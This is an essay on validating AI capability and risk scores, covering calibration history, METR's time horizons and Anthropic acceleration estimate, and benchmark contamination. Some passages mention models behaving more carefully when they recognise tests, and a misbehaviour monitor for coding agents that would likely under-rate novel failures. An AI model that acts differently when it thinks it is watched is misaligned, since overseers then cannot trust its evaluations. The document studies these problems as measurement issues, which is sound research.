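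The absence of reported incidents can still be evidence, depending on how likely an incident would be to become public. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. If such an event had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports would reduce the odds that it had happened by 90%. For a small data leak with a 10% chance of becoming public, the reduction would be only 10%. METR's inference is reasonable because automating a whole field would be hard to hide, but it doesn't apply to failures that are easier to hide.

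A researcher using incidents should define what counts as one, and choose the period and sources to search, before looking at the scores. Within a developer's own logs, comparing the incidents with a random sample of similar uses that went well is a better design. This can show whether failures were more common among models or settings with high risk scores. It gives relative, not absolute, risks and misses any kind of failure that nobody noticed.

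### When action on the score changes the outcome

Suppose a risk score correctly identifies one model as dangerous and another as fairly safe. Without safeguards, the dangerous model would fail 100 times per million uses and the safer one 10 times. The developer adds safeguards to the dangerous model that stop 95% of its failures, so users see 5 failures per million uses from it and 10 from the safer one. The score now appears to rank the models backwards. If the developer had never released the dangerous model, it would have caused no incidents, and a critic could call the warning a false alarm.

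The GPT-5.6 card reports that the cyber safeguards on its largest model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and responded with tighter access, monitoring of all tool use and an initial period of restricted internal use. If Astra causes few cyber incidents, the incident count can't show whether the rating was too high, or was right and the safeguards worked.

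The first remedy is to make separate predictions for the model alone and for the model with its safeguards. The GPT-5.5 forecasts were for the model alone, and OpenAI expected real rates to be lower. To test them fairly, a developer has to record what the model produced or attempted before a filter stopped it. All attempts, including blocked ones, count towards the first prediction, but only those that got through count towards the second. The test is still imperfect, because users who know about a filter may stop trying or try harder.

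**Staged release** lets the developer observe some outcomes before releasing the model to everyone. Ideally, the developer first gives the model to a small random group of users, compares the failure rate with the forecast and then expands access. Volunteers or employees, like Astra's first users, may behave differently from the public. A stage may also be too small to reveal rare failures. If there are no failures in the first 100,000 uses, the next 10 million could still contain about 300. Developers should not omit safeguards against catastrophic risks just to test the score.

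**Replaying past traffic** gives an outcome even for a model that is never released, because no user receives its replies. It also makes the test look like ordinary use, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Agents can't safely repeat old actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections. Replay is still likely to miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

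**Random audits** find failures that the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million uses, and reviewers confirm 400 failures. They then check 10,000 of the unflagged uses at random and find 2 more. That implies about 200 missed failures, so the monitor caught about two-thirds of all failures. With only two cases to estimate from, the number missed could be anywhere from about 24 to 720.

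OpenAI's own figures are evidence that such audits are needed. Its monitor for coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and according to the GPT-5.5 card, people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the company removed each known kind from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on cases it had rated 3. The monitor still rated 95% of these cases 2 or higher, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. An unanticipated failure would therefore probably have been rated below the level people usually review, and a risk score that predicted it would have looked wrong.

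## Calibrate when there is no independent standard

Audits, replayed traffic and forecasts all compare a score with another measurement rather than with the construct itself, because there is no independent standard for how capable or safe a model is. A shopkeeper can check a scale with a one-kilogram weight, but there is no model of known reasoning ability to check a benchmark against.

Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To convert the height of a liquid in a tube into a temperature, they needed the law that connects the two. To find that law by experiment, they had to compare the heights with known temperatures. But they could learn the temperatures between the fixed points only from a thermometer, which already relied on such a law.

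### How physicists chose between thermometers

In the eighteenth century, instrument makers came to use freezing and boiling water as fixed points and to divide the tube between them into equal lengths. Thermometers filled with different fluids then agreed at 0 and 100 because their makers had set them to, and disagreed everywhere else. Chang gives these readings for three liquids at the same temperatures:

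| Liquid | Freezing water | | | | Boiling water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

Suppose a bath warms steadily on the mercury thermometer. The alcohol thermometer rises 22 degrees in the first quarter of the warming and 30 in the last, so the bath seems to warm 1.4 times as fast at the end as at the start. On the water thermometer, it warms more than eight times as fast at the end. Yet the mercury and alcohol readings fit a straight line with an R² of 0.995, which is closer than the 0.977 Donahue found between a capability index and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A fit like Donahue's therefore can't rule out a similar distortion in either measure.

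In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to find the true midpoint by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He assumed the mixture would be at 50 degrees, and mercury thermometers came closest to the values he calculated. But water might take more heat to warm by one degree at some temperatures than at others, and checking this requires a thermometer whose degrees are already known to be equal.

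Victor Regnault, a French physicist, tried in the 1840s to choose between thermometers without any such theory. A body has only one temperature at a time, so he required all thermometers of one type to agree, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. Above 300°C, two made from different glass could differ by several degrees, even though both were correct at 0°C and 100°C, because the glass expands as well as the mercury. Air expands far more than glass, so the choice of glass mattered much less, and Regnault's air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities.

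Regnault could therefore reject a type of thermometer without knowing the true temperature at any point between 0 and 100. But he couldn't prove that the type he kept was right. If air expands unevenly as it warms, all air thermometers have the same error and still agree with each other.

Later physicists corrected part of that distortion. William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, which doesn't depend on any particular fluid. He and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers to measure how gases cool when they expand through a porous plug, and calculated small corrections to the air thermometer from the results. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original. They had already done this with the sense of touch, which gave them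 their first reason to trust thermometers. They later used thermometers to show that touch was unreliable.

Regnault's test is easy to adapt to AI. A researcher could randomly divide the benchmarks behind the ECI into two sets, fit an index to each, and plot one against the other. A bend in the plot would mean that at least one index has uneven steps, even if the two rank every model identically. A straight line would be weaker evidence that the steps are even, because both indices use the same formula and could be distorted in the same way.

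### Testing a model of the instrument

The philosopher Eran Tal, in *Calibration* (2017), describes calibration as building and testing a model of the instrument. An indication is what the instrument displays, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer. A measurement outcome is a claim about the quantity, with an uncertainty. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model of everything that affects the display. For example, the official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom at absolute zero, which no laboratory has. Each laboratory calculates how far its own clock departs from that ideal, and the laboratories then check whether their corrected clocks agree to within the stated uncertainties.

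For an AI benchmark, the indication is the percentage correct, and the model of the instrument should include faults in the items. Suppose 5% of the items have wrong answer keys, so correct answers to them are marked wrong. An AI that answers 90% of all items correctly will score 85.5%, and one that answers 97% correctly will score 92.2%. The real gain is 1.28 in log-odds, but a formula with a ceiling of 100% would record it as 0.69, understating progress near the top by almost half. Setting the ceiling at 95% would fix this, and the researcher could check the correction by having experts examine the answer keys.

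This approach finds distortions with a traceable cause. It does not determine which scale to use once the instrument has no known faults.

### Why good predictions don't make the steps equal

The zero and unit of a latent score are conventions. Changing them doesn't affect whether one gap is twice another, but stretching part of the scale does. In this invented example, a developer releases a model every six months, and the stretched scale counts each point above 130 as two.

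| Model | Original score | Stretched score | Predicted result on a held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 3% |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 8% |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 18% |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 38% |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 62% |

On the original scale C, the predictions come from a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.1(C − 145))

A researcher using the stretched scale gets the same predictions by first halving the part of any score above 130. The two scales therefore give the same error on every benchmark, including those left out of the fit. This means held-out results cannot show whether the developer progressed at a steady 20 points a year, as on the original scale, or doubled its pace to 40 after the third model, as on the stretched scale.

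Most people would prefer the original scale because the stretched one needs a curve with a kink at 130. In physics, simplicity is a good reason to prefer a temperature scale, because the same scale simplifies the laws of gases, engines and radiation, and stretching it would complicate them all. There are few such laws for capability scores. The regular fall in a model's error as training compute rises is one candidate, but the logistic curve is used mostly for convenience.

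### The Rasch model and conjoint measurement

Supporters of the Rasch model argue that equal steps on its ability scale have an observable meaning. If the model holds, raising ability by one unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every item, at every level of ability. Changing the scale in any way other than moving its zero or resizing its unit would break this formula.

But another formula fits the same data equally well. Georg Rasch, who devised the model, originally wrote the odds of success as ability divided by difficulty. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the usual scale become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on his original scale. If a developer's models improve steadily on the usual scale, their improvement therefore accelerates on Rasch's. The ECI is also further from this ideal than a Rasch scale, because its slopes differ between benchmarks, so a one-point gain changes the odds more on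 some than on others.

Duncan Luce and John Tukey took a more general approach in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964). They showed how to test whether two factors, such as ability and difficulty, combine by addition, using only the order of the outcomes and no assumption about the curve. Consider these invented success rates:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 35% |
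| B | 55% | 45% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The models come in the same order on every item, so nothing looks wrong. But A does better on item 2 than B does on item 1, and B does better on item 3 than C does on item 2. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, then

θ_A − b₂ > θ_B − b₁

θ_B − b₃ > θ_C − b₂

Adding the two lines gives θ_A − b₃ > θ_C − b₁, so A should do better on item 3 than C does on item 1. But A scores 35% on item 3 and C scores 40% on item 1, so no choice of abilities and difficulties can reproduce this table, whatever the shape of the curve. If a large enough table passes this test and a few related ones, it fixes the additive scale except for its zero and unit. The researcher can still convert that scale to one on which ability and difficulty multiply, as in Rasch's original formula, so using the additive scale is still a convention.

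The psychologist Joel Michell thinks his field skipped this work. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argues that whether an attribute has a quantitative structure is a scientific hypothesis that could be false. One person might be more anxious than another without being more anxious by any particular amount. Psychologists assumed the structure, he says, and then built instruments as though they had shown it. Michell also pointed out that, oddly, the Rasch model relies on inconsistencies in people's responses to estimate the sizes of the gaps. If each test-taker passed every item below some difficulty and failed every item above it, the data would give only an order.

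Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that fitting a latent variable model does test the hypothesis, though only together with the model's other assumptions. This reply holds for the Rasch model, which often fails to fit the data. It is much weaker for a flexible model that can fit most departures by adjusting its slopes. AI researchers can run Luce and Tukey's test more easily than psychologists, because they can give an AI model the same item thousands of times with no memory carried over between attempts. Michell's objection applies in full to any capability index that has not been tested this way.

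### Human working time as an outside standard

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because its unit, hours of human work, comes from outside the AI scores. But using those hours to measure AI capability still requires assumptions. For example, a horizon that grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours over equal periods is accelerating if measured in hours but steady if measured in doublings. Epoch AI compares trends using the logarithm of the horizon, which treats each doubling as an equal step.

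Each doubling of the time a task takes humans doesn't seem to add the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate difficulty for AI to the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better, so the data favour it over the straight line. This comparison is possible because human time is measured separately, whereas a purely latent score has no separate measure to plot difficulty against.

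*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight trend in time horizons follows almost automatically from METR's logistic curve, since each additional task solved raises the horizon by a similar proportion. The curve affects the size of each increase, but it doesn't determine how many months developers take to produce a model that solves the next task.

The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task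 length would change it, and one could arise if only the strongest programmers finish the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

The gap between METR's tidy tasks and ordinary work may also be growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, so these figures partly reflect their habits.

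Latent and anchored scales can disagree about the same events. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI considers the two results consistent. Both show acceleration, but the sizes differ by more than a factor of two, and an index based on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

### Did Anthropic's progress really double?

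In November 2026 METR applied such a scale to the question of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and then published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which is built partly from Anthropic's own benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says this implies "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

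A safety threshold and an estimate of researchers' productivity both depend on that ratio. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra also estimates how much more productive researchers must have become by squaring the speed-up in software progress. A speed-up of 2 implies that they are 4 times as productive, and a speed-up of 3 implies 9 times, so squaring magnifies any error in the ratio.

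The ratio is

(points gained per year after October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

The scale's zero and unit cancel out of the ratio. But the two rates come from different parts of the scale, because the later models nearly all score higher than the earlier ones. The claim therefore depends on a point in the upper range representing as much capability as a point in the lower range. If an upper point represented only 0.7 times as much, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.3, and the interval would become 1.05 to 1.96. At 0.53 times as much, the acceleration would disappear. The published interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because it was calculated with the scale taken as given.

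METR did vary other parts of the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are below the 95% interval, so these choices affect the estimate more than the interval suggests. METR's explanations for the 1.4 are that Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate of 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models.

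These checks can reveal whether a score depends on particular data. But refitting the same logistic formula to other models or benchmarks can't test whether the score's steps are equal, because each refit keeps that formula's definition of an equal step.

A comparison between developers is more useful here because both have to pass through the same part of the scale. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and then followed a roughly straight line. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, when scores were much higher. If uneven points on the scale had caused Anthropic's change, OpenAI's scores should have sped up again at about the same level. Shrinking the upper range enough to straighten Anthropic's line would make OpenAI seem to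 slow down there. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and OpenAI could really have slowed down. But Anthropic gained on OpenAI however the scale is stretched, whereas the figure of 1.9 depends on the scale.

nostalgebraist uses the comparison to question the cause. Each company may have sped up once, when it began training models to reason on a large scale, and Anthropic may simply have done so later. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The shape of the change is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches the data well.

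In its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that it could be overestimating the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It could also be underestimating the acceleration because AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The wider conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks". thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3, a range that is a better guide to the uncertainty than the statistical interval.

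Saturation makes the upper part of the scale especially hard to check. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic has published about its index, reports that most of the benchmarks were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. Later models score higher, so a few hard benchmarks largely determine how far apart they appear. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure in public models.

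The best available check would be another scale with its own unit. Training compute is a candidate, because engineers can count operations. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, that is a definite amount of progress, although treating every halving as equal is still an assumption. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether progress also doubled when measured in compute.

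## Find and break links between the calibration and the models

Anthropic trains the models that AECI ranks and writes some of the benchmarks in the index. If its training suits those benchmarks in ways that don't help elsewhere, its models will do well on both the index and any other test with the same bias, and the agreement will look like validation. This is entanglement, meaning any dependence between the calibration and either the measured models or the criterion that can make a prediction succeed for the wrong reason. Holding data out doesn't remove it, because the held-out results have the same bias.

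### How a shared artefact fakes validation

An artefact is anything that moves scores for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as a grader's preferences. Suppose a score is the sum of three independent parts: real ability with a variance of 0.25, an artefact with 0.5 and noise with 0.25. The total variance is 1. The score's correlation with a criterion is

shared variance ÷ √(variance of score × variance of criterion)

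| What the criterion contains | Shared variance | Criterion's variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, the same artefact and fresh noise | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ability and fresh noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Ability, fresh noise and an unrelated artefact of the same size | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.75 would satisfy most researchers, although only a third of the shared variance comes from ability. Longer tests make the result look even better. If neither measure had any noise, the first correlation would rise to 1.00 and the second only to 0.58.

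Relying on the contaminated criterion would also lead the researcher to keep the worse version of the score. Removing the artefact would raise the score's correlation with the clean criterion from 0.35 to 0.50 but lower its correlation with the contaminated one from 0.75 to 0.35.

Personnel psychologists have long called this problem criterion contamination. In the standard example, a supervisor sees new employees' test scores and rates their work accordingly, so the test seems to predict good work. In the extreme case, the score and the criterion come from the same answers. This was the case in Zhang and colleagues' check of 35 mathematical abilities, 18 of which correlated above 0.7 with the criterion on at least two of three benchmarks.

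### Eight links to look for

Two tests may share a format, as Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks. An analyst can also leak results while splitting the data. The table lists eight other links.

| Link | Sign | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark material in training data | Newer models lose more than older ones when someone alters the items | Private items written after training |
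| Items kept because current models failed them | Those models and their relatives do worse here than on other benchmarks | Choose items by content or by human results |
| Difficulties estimated from the ranked models | A model's score moves when the fit leaves out its family | Freeze item properties estimated from other models |
| A grader related to the models it grades | Related models lose ground under another grader | Programs, unrelated graders and a sample marked by people |
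| A test setup tuned to one developer | The ranking changes with the setup | Run every model in every setup |
| An index built from a developer's own benchmarks | The developer's models rank higher on it than on outside indices | Recalculate it without those benchmarks |
| Models that recognise tests | Behaviour differs between obvious tests and realistic ones | Make tests resemble ordinary use |
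| A score that becomes a target | The target benchmark rises faster than similar ones that nobody optimises for | Keep some benchmarks out of all training decisions |

### Benchmark material in training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models' scores on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study also found that base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

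The reproduced answers are hard to explain without leaked test material. The falls in score are weaker evidence of a leak, since the changes may have made the tasks harder. Testing models that finished training before DeepSWE came out could settle this. If they score 60% on both versions, the versions are equally hard and the newer models' falls probably come from familiarity. If the older models also fall by 13 to 16 points, the added difficulty is enough to explain the newer models' falls.

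Leaks may matter most on hard tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it flagged as contaminated from two bug-fixing benchmarks and recalculated the ten best results on each. The share of bugs solved fell by up to 11.8% of its original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people one to four hours, all ten results fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on tasks that take up to an hour. On Multi-SWE-bench, submissions that used the same model with different scaffolds fell by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the contamination comes from the models rather than the scaffolds. These falls would overstate the effect of contamination if the check was more likely to flag tasks that models had solved.

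*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak more, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate. The two positions are compatible. A model that has seen an easy task could often have solved it anyway, so removing that task lowers its score only slightly. The argument about specialists also doesn't apply to bug-fixing benchmarks, whose easy and hard tasks both come from public code.

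*The Benchmark Ceiling* also argues that exposure lowers an item's discrimination, but exposure can raise it. Random exposure would lower it, because some weak models would pass from memory. In practice, the newest models are usually both the strongest and the most likely to have seen an item. If ten old models fail the item and ten new ones recall the answer, IRT gives it a very high discrimination, and an adaptive test will pick it early.

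Searching the web for test questions misses much of the leakage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a behavioural test to estimate memorisation in MMLU's science and technical subjects at 55.9%, about 38 points above what a web search could find. One behavioural test is to ask a model for the exact wording of a wrong answer option, which nobody could work out from the question. Another, described in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), is to give a model the same problem in separate sessions, on the assumption that a memorised solution will come out the same each time. Answers to easy problems will also come out the same, so matching answers are better evidence of memorisation on hard problems.

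A pass can be suspicious in itself if the test rejects correct solutions, because the model may have known what the test checks for. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that OpenAI audited 138 failures by its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified and attributed 59.4% of them to flawed tests.

### Items that models helped to choose

Benchmark makers often discard questions that current models can answer. Suppose models A, B and C each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions. B solves 450 of the questions that A solves, and C, a close relative of A, solves 570 of them. If the maker keeps only the 400 questions that A failed, B scores 37.5% (150 questions), C scores 7.5% (30 questions) and A scores close to zero, although the three models are equally capable. A second benchmark filtered with A would put them in the same order and seem to confirm the first.

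If the maker chooses questions by human results instead, many will be too easy for the best models. As a compromise, the maker can filter questions with a model that nobody intends to rank, although models related to it will still be at a disadvantage.

Estimating item difficulties from the models being ranked creates a less visible bias. Hardy and colleagues warn that large model families skew the fitted structure towards themselves. For example, if 12 of 20 calibration models come from one family and pass an item 90% of the time, while the other eight pass it 40% of the time, the overall pass rate is 70%. If all 20 have an ability of 0, the Rasch model gives the item a difficulty of −0.85. The other eight models alone would give it 0.41. When all models take the same items, the bias can't change their order under the Rasch model, because the order depends only on the number of correct answers.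 But in an adaptive test, a model that passes half of a set of such items would get an ability estimate about 1.25 units too low.

### Graders, setups and home-made indices

An AI grader that favours its own developer's models will favour them on every test it marks, so using it for both the score and the criterion produces the 0.75 in the worked example. Switching graders shows how much of the agreement depends on one grader's bias. It can't reveal mistakes that all AI graders make, so people should also mark a random sample.

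Changing the test setup can shift a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test in a setup its developer adapted to it, but 70% in the standard setup, where a rival company's model scores 80%. The first model is 20 points ahead or 10 points behind, depending on which of its scores you use.

Both of the first model's results are valid. The standard setup shows how models perform with the same help, and the adapted setup shows what a developer can get from its own model. A fair comparison of what developers can get from their models also needs the rival's score in a setup adapted to the rival. One developer may still have put more work into the adaptation than the other, so the plan should give each the same amount of time and number of attempts.

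For an index such as AECI, the most direct check is to calculate it with and without the developer's own benchmarks and see whether the developer's models keep their lead over other companies' models. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the internal results. A public index doesn't fully solve the problem, since developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks.

### Recognised tests and targets

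If a model behaves more carefully whenever it recognises a test, its results on two recognisable tests will agree with each other but not with its behaviour in use. Realistic tests, such as replayed conversations, weaken this link, but nobody can be sure they have removed it, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

Truong and colleagues say that benchmarks increasingly serve as targets for developers rather than as scientific instruments. In the worked example, if a developer trains many versions of a model and releases one that scores 2 standard deviations above the average, the expected contributions to that lead are proportional to the variances: 0.5 from ability, 1.0 from the artefact and 0.5 from luck. A retest removes the luck but not the artefact. The released version is still expected to be better than average, but only by a quarter of what its score suggests.

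This can happen even if no test item enters the training data. MaxxBench's results fit this explanation as well as memorisation, because training on many similar tasks may also produce a model that depends on their usual form. A benchmark that developers never see would avoid the problem, but results that influence decisions tend to become known, and developers then target that benchmark too.

### Frozen properties and private items

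If a researcher freezes the item properties after the first fit and uses them to score every later model, new models can't change old scores or the difficulty of the items they face.

However, freezing item difficulties makes leaks harder to notice, because a leaked item keeps its old difficulty even though it is now easier for models that have memorised it. For example, a model with an ability of 0 should pass 10 of 20 items that each have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If it has memorised five of them, it will pass those five and about half of the other 15, or about 12.5 in total. Its estimated ability then rises from 0 to ln(12.5 ÷ 7.5), or 0.51. Researchers can catch this by adding some new items to each round of testing and comparing the ability estimates from the old and new items.

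Those new items work best if someone writes them after the model's training ends and keeps them private. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* explains why rewording old items isn't enough. Rewording stops a model from relying on word-for-word recall, but some models have a looser familiarity with the material, which only new items can detect.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated new multiple-choice problems and tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could reconstruct missing answer options. All three succeeded far less often than on existing benchmarks, but they still succeeded sometimes. The researchers suspect that some of the generated problems follow patterns that make the next option guessable, so writing new items doesn't guarantee new kinds of problems.

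Private items also lack known difficulties, and running them on many models to measure difficulty exposes the items. Truong and colleagues describe predicting difficulty from an item's features instead. For reading tests in grades 3 to 8, such predictions correlated 0.77 with difficulties measured on pupils. That leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and the method is untested for multi-step reasoning and interactive tasks. It is safer to have a few old models answer both the old and new items, since neither set can be in their training data if both were written after those models were trained.

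### Rating what each item demands

An outside anchor gives items a difficulty that doesn't depend on any AI model's results. METR uses the time each task takes people. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues use ratings of what each item requires.

They wrote 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 could solve an item at level 4, and one in 10,000 could solve an item at level 5. A separate rating records how hard an item's answer is to guess.

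GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team keeps the items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, finds the model's success rate at each level of demand and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on about 3,800 items, of which it passed 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the 699 hardest items would lower its pass rate to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Including other models in the study wouldn't change its ability either.

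The team then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using the ratings to estimate the model's chance of passing each item. The table compares the AUC of these predictors on held-out items with that of predictors that use other information. The AUCs are averaged over the models, with more weight on the stronger ones. The last two rows come from the study's supplement.

| Information about the item | Random items held out | Whole tasks held out | Whole benchmarks held out |
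|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Its text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The average of numerical codes for its words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only how unusual, long and guessable it is | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings did as well as the language model on random items and better on new benchmarks, as one would hope from a description of the task itself. Their probabilities were also accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

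The bottom two rows are less favourable to the full set. On new benchmarks, one overall difficulty rating came within 0.05 of it, so most of the predictive power doesn't require 18 separate abilities. The three features in the last row don't measure skill, but they alone achieved more than half of the full set's advantage over guessing (0.14 of 0.25). They aren't purely artefacts, since long and unusual items also tend to demand more skill. Without them, the remaining ratings still reached 0.73.

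Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on random items, and AUC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.83. For OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that reasons before answering, AUC fell from 0.85 on random items to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

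GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models under test, so it might have rated items as hard because it couldn't solve them. The team repeated the analysis with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, and the average AUCs barely changed, at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on random items. The results therefore probably don't depend on GPT-4o rating its own test, though human ratings would be a stricter check on habits that language models share.

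Some links between the calibration and the models remain. The levels are judgements, because nobody gave the items to samples of 10,000 people. The items come from public benchmarks, and a rater can only guess which items were in a model's training data. The abilities of the strongest models are also partly assumed. To make each curve fall, the team added an imaginary point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half the weight in the fit. A model that passes more than half of the level-5 items gets an ability above 5 that depends heavily on this point. Today's models are much stronger than the 15 in the study, so they would need harder items, for which the team proposes a second set of scales.

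### Change the property on purpose

All of these remedies compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once. A researcher can test the score more directly with an experiment, by training a particular skill into only some copies of one model and checking whether the score changes as predicted while unrelated scores stay the same.

For the word-problem score, the predictions could be as follows.

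| Extra training | Word problems | Scheduling | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step puzzles unlike either test | Rises | Rises | No change |
| One-step problems worded like the test | No change | No change | No change |
| Encyclopaedia articles | No change | No change | Rises |

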